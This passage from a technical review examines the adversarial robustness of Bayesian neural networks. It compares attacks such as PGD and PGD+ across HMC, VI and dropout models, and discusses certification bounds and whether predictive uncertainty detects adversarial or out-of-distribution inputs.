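An attacker can also avoid averaging gradients by attacking one deterministic network and using the resulting adversarial examples against the BNN. In 2020, Däubener and colleagues trained convolutional networks with mean-field VI, set every weight to its posterior mean, and ran FGSM on the resulting deterministic networks. The transferred images were about as effective as those from FGSM with gradients averaged over five posterior samples on MNIST and seven on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the transferred attack took 88 milliseconds per batch of images, compared with 366 for the five-sample version.

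When attacks were computed on the mean network and transferred to the BNN, PGD worked less well than FGSM because its extra steps exploited peculiarities of the mean network that the BNN did not share. PGD with gradients from posterior samples was generally stronger than the transferred attack, beating it on both datasets with five samples per step but not with one.

The attack works because mean-field VI places all its samples around a single setting of the weights, and the network at that setting shares much of their vulnerability. It would make little sense for the exact posterior, because swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, does not change the function the network computes. Every unit in the layer therefore has the same posterior distribution and the same mean weights, so a network built from the exact means would have identical units and would predict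 poorly. If the attack failed against a well-mixed HMC network, that would not be evidence of robustness.

Däubener and colleagues also noticed the problem that Feng and colleagues would identify four years later. They had based their networks on those of Carbone and colleagues, and the probability of the correct class often reached 1, which left them unable to compute a gradient. They avoided this with a loss based on the logits,

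$$Z_t - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i,$$

where $Z_t$ is the logit of the true class. The attacker tries to make this margin negative. It does not flatten out when a network becomes very confident, because it never passes through the softmax. So a separate group had already found saturation in networks closely related to the 2020 ones, and had worked around it, though this evidence concerns VI and not HMC.

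Feng and colleagues used a transferred attack on a larger model with dropout that classifies photographs as cats or dogs. With a budget of 10/255, the gradients became small during a 40-step PGD attack, so they attacked the same network with dropout turned off. They then started another 40 steps from the resulting images, this time targeting the model's uncertainty. The combined attack reduced the model's accuracy to 2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

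### How many networks each side samples

The same stochastic model can be more or less robust depending on how many networks the attacker samples. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, derive a sufficient condition for a prediction to withstand an attack computed from a given set of samples. According to their analysis, using more samples makes the attack stronger but never fully removes the effect of randomness, and the number of samples the defender uses does not affect robustness. They also find that robustness is higher when gradients vary more between networks and when the expected gradient is shorter.

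A first-order calculation shows where these effects come from. Let the mean gradient of the correct class's score over the posterior have length 1, and let individual gradients vary around it with a total variance of 100, so that a single network's gradient is about 10 long. The attacker moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ against an average of $n$ sampled gradients. If the defender draws new networks, the expected score drops by about

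$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 + 100/n}}.$$

This formula does not include the number of networks the defender draws, because that number affects how much the answer fluctuates but not its expected value.

The situation is different if the attacker knows which $n$ networks the defender will use. The attacker then follows the exact gradient of the function under attack, and the drop is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + 100/n}$. In units of $\varepsilon$, the two cases compare as follows:

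| Networks $n$ | Defender draws new networks | Defender uses the attacker's networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10.05 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The right-hand column may explain why the fixed attacks of Carbone and colleagues lost most of their effect as the number of networks grew. Averaging should cause this when the individual gradients are large but their mean is small. Masking by rounding may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the trend.

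The calculation also distinguishes two sources of robustness that Däubener and Fischer's condition combines. A small mean gradient limits the first-order damage of any attack, however many samples the attacker takes. High gradient variance is the stochastic form of gradient masking, because it only makes the best direction harder to estimate, and an attacker with more computing time can overcome it.

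### The disagreement at small budgets

The sharpest remaining conflict in the evidence is over small perturbation budgets. With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, Bortolussi and colleagues measured 86.4% accuracy under PGD for HMC and 33.4% for SGD. Feng and colleagues plotted robust accuracy for a range of budgets up to the standard ones and found no marked advantage for BNNs over ordinary networks at any of them.

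To draw the curves, they varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and number of training epochs, and plotted the highest and lowest accuracy at each budget. The range was wide at small budgets, where both the random seed and the training settings mattered, and almost disappeared at the largest budget. Comparing one BNN with one ordinary network at a small budget can therefore be misleading. Bortolussi and colleagues give results for only one architecture per method, without a range. Still, a 53-point gap would be large even for a quantity that varies this much.

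The two groups' experiments on MNIST differed in many other ways:

| | Bortolussi and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer, fully connected | Four layers, convolutional |
| Training images for HMC | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| HMC samples | 250 | 100 |
| HMC trajectory length | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Attack gradient | Average loss, 50 samples | Predictive loss, 10 samples |
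| PGD steps | 15 | 40 |
| Clean accuracy, HMC | 91.4% | 99.26% |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary network | 98.4% | 99.34% |

The attack gradient used by Bortolussi and colleagues favours the BNN in their experiments. For a single network, the average loss and the predictive loss are the same, so their attack on the SGD network had the right objective. Against the HMC network, the same attack could keep raising the loss of sampled networks that already misclassified the input, instead of changing the BNN's overall prediction. Nobody has reported how much of the BNN's 53-point advantage would remain if the attack used the predictive loss.

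About 95% of the HMC network's correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with about 34% of the SGD network's. The difference in clean accuracy therefore cannot directly account for the gap in accuracy under attack, though the HMC network's looser fit to the data could still contribute indirectly.

Both sets of results are also compatible with real protection. Bortolussi and colleagues used a fully connected network and a chain that moved further between samples, so their samples may have had opposing gradients, which cancel when averaged. Feng and colleagues' samples stayed close together.

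Yuan and colleagues used the genetic algorithm on HMC networks of the same general design, with one fully connected hidden layer, at the same budget of 0.1. The networks were about 95% accurate under PGD, but the genetic algorithm found many adversarial examples that PGD and ZOO missed. The 86.4% could therefore be a similar overestimate, which would not be detectable from the PGD and ZOO results of Bortolussi and colleagues.

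### Bounds that do not depend on an attack

Certification methods compute limits on the model's output over all permitted inputs, rather than searching for an adversarial example. If the lower limit for the correct class exceeds the upper limit for every other class, no attack restricted to those inputs can succeed. Robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound.

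The simplest technique is interval bound propagation. For a network with fixed weights, it represents the permitted inputs as a box with centre $c$ and radius $r$ in each coordinate. A layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$ transforms them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The activation function then acts on the ends of each interval, and the next layer repeats the calculation.

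For one layer with one output, the interval bound is exact. In the earlier linear model with 784 weights of magnitude 0.1 and a budget of 0.1, the radius is 7.84, which is also the largest change an attack can make to the output. The bound is looser for deeper networks because a box ignores relations between units. If two hidden units both equal $x$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$.

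A BNN adds uncertainty about the weights. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, handle it by sampling boxes of weights as well, propagating intervals through them, and integrating the posterior over the boxes. This works whatever method produced the posterior. They distinguish two properties:

- **Probabilistic robustness** is the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior gives an acceptable output at every permitted input.
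- **Decision robustness** holds if the decision of the whole BNN is acceptable at every permitted input.

The theorem on vanishing gradients concerns the averaged prediction, so decision robustness is the relevant property. The earlier example of two networks with linear logits, $1 + 10t$ and $1 - 10t$, shows how much it can differ from probabilistic robustness. With a budget of 0.15, each network misclassifies some perturbed input within the budget, so the probabilistic robustness is zero, but the averaged prediction is correct for all of them, so the BNN has decision robustness.

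Interval methods may be unable to certify an averaged prediction even when it is robust. In a two-network example, a method that finds the worst input for each network separately gives both a minimum true-class probability of 0.38. The resulting lower bound on their average is also 0.38, which is too low to guarantee the right answer. But the networks reach 0.38 at opposite ends of the input range, and the true minimum of their average is 0.65. Bounding each network separately leaves out the cancellation that is supposed to protect BNNs, so a failed certificate does not show that the protection is absent.

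A box of weights must also be large to contain much of the posterior, but small to give a tight bound. With 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of each mean contains all the weights with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-21}$. At four standard deviations, the probability is about 94%, but the weight intervals passed through the network are twice as wide.

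*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) uses dynamic programming to bound a BNN's expected prediction, working backwards from the output. It treats the network's layers as successive states of a random system. It first bounds the expected prediction as a function of the last hidden layer's values, then uses that result to bound it as a function of the layer before, and so on back to the image. At each stage, it replaces the exact function with simpler piecewise-linear functions that lie above and below it.

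This order of calculation suits the theory better, because averaging over a layer's weights before searching for the worst input can preserve some of the cancellation that is lost with separate bounds. Averaging one layer at a time requires the weights of different layers to be independent, which they are under mean-field VI but generally not in the exact posterior. Adams and colleagues report bounds up to four orders of magnitude tighter than those of earlier methods, and a similar gain in computational efficiency.

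Certificates do not yet resolve the dispute, because they usually cover much smaller changes to the input than the attacks use. Feng and colleagues make this point about certified robustness in general. A network certified only for very small changes could be as robust at a perturbation size of 0.1 as Bortolussi and colleagues report, or it could have no robustness at that size.

*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), by Wicker, Laurenti and others, uses interval bounds during training. Its attack code contained some of the same errors as the 2020 code. For each sampled network, the method computes a lower bound on the probability of the true class over all permitted inputs and uses this bound in the likelihood, so weights that classify a whole region correctly gain posterior probability. Replacing the bound with an attack would lose the guarantee for the whole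 region, because the attack may miss the worst input.

Feng and colleagues object that this changes the likelihood, so the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. Any robustness it achieves comes from the training objective and is not evidence that ordinary Bayesian averaging protects a network.

### A BNN with a model of the attacker

A 2025 study compares a BNN with and without such help. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ over the altered inputs $x'$ that might replace a clean input $x$. During training, they substitute for the usual likelihood an average over possible attacks:

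$$p(y \mid x, w) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x, w)}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big].$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which the attack is certain and the posterior shrinks to a single network. Feng and colleagues' objection is weaker here because the model explicitly includes the attacker and the posterior is the correct one for that model, although variational inference again only approximates it.

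The MNIST experiments used convolutional BNNs trained with VI. The attacker could perturb each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 2. This is about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly over all 784 pixels, but the attacker could also make larger changes to fewer pixels. PGD took 50 steps.

| Training or defence | Clean | One-step PGD | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VI, no defence | 96% | 32% | 6% |
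| Adversarial training with one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of several attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks generated by another network | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Purification at test time | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The undefended BNN was almost completely vulnerable, and PGD did more damage than its one-step version, as expected. These results agree with those of Feng and colleagues for VI, and they come from a separate group that measured the attack budget differently. When training included a model of the attacker, the BNN kept 60% to 70% accuracy under the same attack and lost almost no clean accuracy.

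The advantage over adversarial training is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The baseline was trained on one-step attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues had shown that this can mask a network's gradient near the training images instead of making the network robust. The baseline's drop from 44% to 14% fits that explanation. Arce and colleagues did not include a separate baseline trained on iterative attacks, the version of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues made standard.

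The purification defence infers which clean images could have led to the altered one, using the training images as candidates, and averages the BNN's predictions for them. This step can itself make gradients uninformative, much as rounding does, so a gradient-free attack on the complete system is also needed to show whether the 81% reflects real robustness.

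## Whether predictive uncertainty reveals adversarial inputs

Even if an attacker can change a BNN's answer, the new answer may have high predictive uncertainty. A user who rejects uncertain predictions would then avoid most of the harm, but would also reject some genuine inputs. Gal and Smith's conditions would guarantee this protection, and an attacker can defeat it only by making the BNN give a wrong answer with low uncertainty.

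### Kinds of uncertainty and selective prediction

A BNN can be uncertain because the input is ambiguous or because its sampled networks disagree. The entropy of the predictive mean, called total uncertainty, is the sum of the two:

$$H\big[\bar p(x)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[H\big[p(x,w)\big]\Big] \;+\; I(x).$$

The first term on the right is the data uncertainty (or aleatoric uncertainty), which is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second is the model uncertainty (or epistemic uncertainty), which is the mutual information that Gal and Smith used. With two classes, the terms behave as follows:

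| Probability the networks give the true class | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| All 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

An attacker wants the situation in the last row, where every network confidently gives the same wrong answer and so neither kind of uncertainty reveals the attack.

In selective prediction, the user sets a threshold on the BNN's uncertainty, measured by entropy, and rejects any input whose entropy is above it. Feng and colleagues score this rule by average selective accuracy. They reject the most uncertain 0%, 1%, and so on up to 99% of the test images, measure the accuracy on the rest each time, and average the 100 results.

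Their test sets for detecting attacks contain equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Suppose the BNN classifies all the clean ones correctly and all the adversarial ones wrongly. A perfect detector rejects the adversarial images first. After it has rejected a fraction $r$ of the test set, with $r$ below one half, the accuracy on the rest is

$$\frac{0.5}{1-r},$$

which reaches 100% at $r = 0.5$ and stays there. The average is about 84.4%. A detector that rejects all the clean images first scores about 15.6%, and random rejection scores 50%. Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, but those figures assume that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate. The corrected limits matter for reading their results, because several scores that seem to lie a little above the minimum are in fact at it.

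### Early claims of detection

The usual argument for detection is that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, where a BNN should be uncertain. According to Feng and colleagues, Reuben Feinman and three co-authors claimed in 2017 to detect adversarial examples using the uncertainty of dropout networks. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke their method later that year, along with most others of the time.

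Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four kinds of BNN on MNIST: mean-field VI, VI that allows some correlation between weights, Monte Carlo dropout, and probabilistic backpropagation, which updates a Gaussian for each weight as it processes the data. They attacked with FGSM, using the gradient of the predictive loss over 100 sampled networks, and derived the weighted-mean formula for this gradient. Feng and colleagues later recommended using the same gradient.

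Accuracy fell quickly, so Rawat and colleagues did not claim that BNNs resist attack. But total uncertainty, mutual information and the variation ratio (the share of sampled networks whose prediction differs from the most common one) all rose with the strength of the attack. Attacks transferred from an ordinary convolutional network had the same effect. Since random noise also raised the uncertainty, the researchers suggested that BNNs may treat adversarial images as inputs far from the training data.

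They did not build a detector or measure how many clean images one would wrongly reject. Some of their results also count against the argument. The network trained with probabilistic backpropagation was highly confident about two kinds of meaningless noise image, even though these were far from any digit.

FGSM is also a poor test of detection because it often stops too early. Suppose an attack on a two-class problem lowers the predictive mean for the true class from 0.99 to 0.01. The entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69 at the decision boundary, then falls back to 0.06. A weak attack leaves the image just past the boundary, where the BNN is wrong but uncertain. A stronger attack continues until the BNN is as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one. So even if uncertainty rises as a weak attack is strengthened, it may not stay high under a better attack.

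### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal, who had also proposed the idealised conditions, tested detection on a harder problem in 2018. They used ten steps of PGD to attack a large dropout network that classified photographs of cats and dogs, and reported that model uncertainty in particular could help detect the attacks. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found the double softmax, along with two faults that affected the comparison.

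The first fault was in batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but at test time it should use fixed values saved from training. Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode, so the prediction for one image depended on the other images in its batch. Because the code processed clean, adversarial and noisy images separately, the detector could have picked up differences between the batches that would not occur in real use.

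The other fault affected the noisy images used for comparison. Their pixel values spanned a range of roughly 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of the picture and made all the noisy images look alike, and the network was very certain about them. If noisy images count as normal inputs, their artificially low uncertainty makes the adversarial images easier to distinguish, and the detector looks better than it is.

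After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, rejecting uncertain images no longer raised the accuracy on the rest, and model uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty. Under 40-step PGD, the network rejected clean images before adversarial ones. Smith and Gal had instead measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which compares the share of attacks caught with the share of false alarms. Feng and colleagues did not recompute it, so their correction does not show how far the original score would have fallen.

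### Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes have better-understood uncertainty than BNNs, but it can also fail to reveal adversarial inputs. Feng and colleagues credit the 2018 attack by Grosse and her co-authors with first showing that an attacker can evade Bayesian detection.

The earlier example with training points at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ shows one reason detection is hard. If an attacker moves the input from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.3)$, off the line that contains the data, the standard deviation of the prediction rises from 0 to 0.29. The standard deviation is also 0.29 at $(1.3,0)$, a clean input on the line and equally far from the training point, so a threshold that accepts the clean input will also accept the altered one. This kind of uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples, and new clean inputs are also some distance from them.

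### A two-stage attack on accuracy and uncertainty

Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to attack selective prediction. It first takes 40 PGD steps to make the BNN's answer wrong, then another 40 to lower the total uncertainty while keeping every pixel within the original budget. The order matters because lowering the uncertainty of a clean image would usually make the BNN more confident in the right answer, whereas doing so after the image is misclassified makes it more confident in the wrong one.

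The attacker does not need the true label because the first stage uses the BNN's prediction on the clean image. In the experiments, the two-stage attack worked better than 80 steps against either accuracy alone or a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

They attacked the small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same budgets as in their accuracy tests. The average selective accuracies were as follows:

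| Method | MNIST PGD | MNIST PGD+ | Fashion PGD | Fashion PGD+ | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-10 PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.16% | 60.16% | 47.73% | 41.30% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.58% | 27.33% | 31.92% | 28.89% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
| Mean-field VI | 35.28% | 20.28% | 30.68% | 24.92% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| Function-space VI | 38.79% | 17.52% | 30.94% | 24.17% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

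For the three less computationally demanding methods, every score is far below the 50% expected from random rejection. A user who discarded these BNNs' most uncertain predictions would mostly discard correct ones. Even ordinary PGD, which is not designed to evade detection, had this effect, because it keeps raising the loss after the prediction has become wrong. The second stage lowered the score most for function-space VI on MNIST, by 21 points, but raised it slightly for dropout on MNIST.

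Under FGSM, by contrast, selective prediction seemed to work, with scores between 62.03% and 88.53% across the three datasets. The highest score exceeds the 84.4% limit because FGSM failed to fool the BNN on many of the images. Results like these would have supported the claim that Rawat and colleagues based on FGSM alone.

Feng and colleagues also cite a 2022 theorem by Florian Tramèr, which shows how to turn a reliable detector of adversarial examples into a robust classifier, though the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. So if detection were easy, robust classification would be possible in principle. Feng and colleagues conclude that claims about detection deserve as much scrutiny as claims about robust accuracy.

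### Inputs from outside the training distribution

BNNs also use uncertainty to recognise inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. This is called out-of-distribution detection or semantic shift detection, and BNNs often do it better than ordinary networks. Earlier work had attacked this detection in ordinary networks, deep ensembles and Gaussian processes, and Feng and colleagues describe their study as the first to attack it in BNNs.

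They mixed each normal test set with an equal number of images from another dataset. The MNIST networks received clothing from Fashion-MNIST, the Fashion-MNIST networks received digits, and the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers. Any answer to one of these foreign images counts as an error. The attacker altered only the foreign images, using PGD to lower their total uncertainty, and left the normal ones untouched. The average selective accuracies before and after the attack were:

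| Method | MNIST before | MNIST after | Fashion before | Fashion after | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.92% | 47.16% | 77.57% | 45.14% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.88% | 20.01% | 77.14% | 21.40% | 77.51% | 15.31% |
| Mean-field VI | 83.92% | 18.03% | 75.26% | 16.81% | 79.16% | 15.33% |
| Function-space VI | 84.10% | 15.45% | 76.75% | 15.15% | 80.54% | 15.24% |

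Before the attack, detection on MNIST was nearly perfect. After it, function-space VI on all three datasets and every method on CIFAR-10 scored about 15%, the lowest possible score. These BNNs rejected nearly all the normal images before the out-of-distribution ones.

This attack is arguably easier than an attack on accuracy, because the attacker only has to make the BNN confident in any class, and the digit classifiers were never trained to be uncertain about images of clothing.

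### What HMC retains

In both tests, HMC did clearly better than the methods that need less computation. Under PGD+, it beat the next-best method by 33 points on MNIST and 12 on Fashion-MNIST. In the out-of-distribution test, it led by 27 and 24 points. On MNIST, it was the only method whose uncertainty still helped to detect attacks, and its score was about 30% of the way from random rejection to perfect detection. Feng and colleagues write that all methods came close to the minimum under attack, but HMC did not.

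HMC scored below 50% in the other three cases, though only slightly below random rejection in the out-of-distribution test. The attack made HMC's uncertainty useless in that test, whereas it made the other methods' uncertainty misleading.

HMC was also less confident in its errors. Under PGD+ on MNIST, the average negative log-likelihood was 4.45 for HMC and between 10.03 and 10.84 for the others. A value of 4.45 corresponds to a true-class probability of about 0.012, and a value of 10 to about 0.00005.

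Better sampling of the posterior may explain this advantage, but the experiment cannot establish that because the HMC chain was short and the network was trained on a small dataset. The HMC network was also less confident on clean digits, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.20, compared with at most 0.02 for the other methods.

The attack on HMC may also have been too weak. At each step, the attacker lowered the entropy of an average over 10 networks, but the BNN made its predictions with 100. When networks disagree, averaging over more of them gives a higher entropy on average, so an image with low entropy over 10 networks may still have enough entropy over 100 to be detected. PGD lowered accuracy so effectively that gradient-free attacks were unnecessary for that test, but the same reasoning does not apply to HMC's uncertainty on MNIST, which PGD+ only partly defeated. Feng and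 colleagues left the effect of smaller budgets on detection to future work.

### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

PGD+ is a practical combination of two existing attacks. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) derives more general attacks, which apply to regression as well as classification and need only samples from the model's predictions.

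One family targets a single predicted quantity, such as the mean of a regression or the vector of class probabilities. If $\mu(x')$ is the expected value of this quantity at the altered input $x'$ and $G^*$ is the attacker's target, the attack minimises

$$J(x') = \|\mu(x') - G^*\|^2, \qquad \nabla J(x') = 2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)^{\top}\,\nabla \mu(x').$$

The gradient is a product of two expectations. Estimating both from the same samples would correlate their errors and bias the product, so the algorithm draws separate samples for each. To make a digit classifier as uncertain as possible, the attacker sets every class's target probability to one tenth.

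The other family chooses a complete target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the BNN's predictive distribution. The gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla_{x'}\, p(y \mid x', w)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]}\right].$$

When the target puts all its probability on one class, this is the predictive-loss gradient for that class. A ratio of two sample averages is biased when there are few samples. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by occasionally using many more samples to estimate a correction, which they weight more heavily because they compute it rarely.

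They tested both attacks on a small MNIST network that had two hidden layers of ten units each and was trained with VI. The foreign images came from notMNIST, which contains letters from A to J in the same format as the digits. Without an attack, the BNN had low entropy on digits and higher entropy on letters. An attack with a budget of 0.5 nearly erased this difference. When they kept only the images with the lowest entropy from an equal mix of digits and letters, accuracy fell sharply at every threshold.

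This budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so it is not comparable with the 0.3 per pixel that Feng and colleagues used. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by about 0.018. The result shows that very faint changes can evade detection. However, the network was far smaller than those in the other experiments, and a larger one might behave differently.

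Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters. An attacker can raise the entropy of valid inputs to make a system reject them. The researchers' experiments with linear regression suggest why raising entropy is easy. With 1,000 well-spread training points, they could hardly change the predictive uncertainty, because nearly all of it came from noise in the data. The same attack succeeded when the two input variables were almost perfectly correlated, because the data barely varied in one direction. Image data barely vary in many directions. If a BNN's uncertainty rises off the data manifold, as Gal and Smith require, an attacker can raise it by moving an input off the manifold.

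Arce and colleagues also attacked a tiny regression network they had trained with a self-tuning version of HMC to predict wine quality. With a budget of 0.7, they moved the whole predictive distribution and raised the probability of a quality score above 7.5 from nearly zero to over 0.9. But the perturbation was large relative to the input, since the wine whose measurements they list has a feature vector with a length of only about 0.75. They did not attack an image classifier trained with HMC, so nobody has yet used these methods on the one type of network that kept some ability to detect PGD+.
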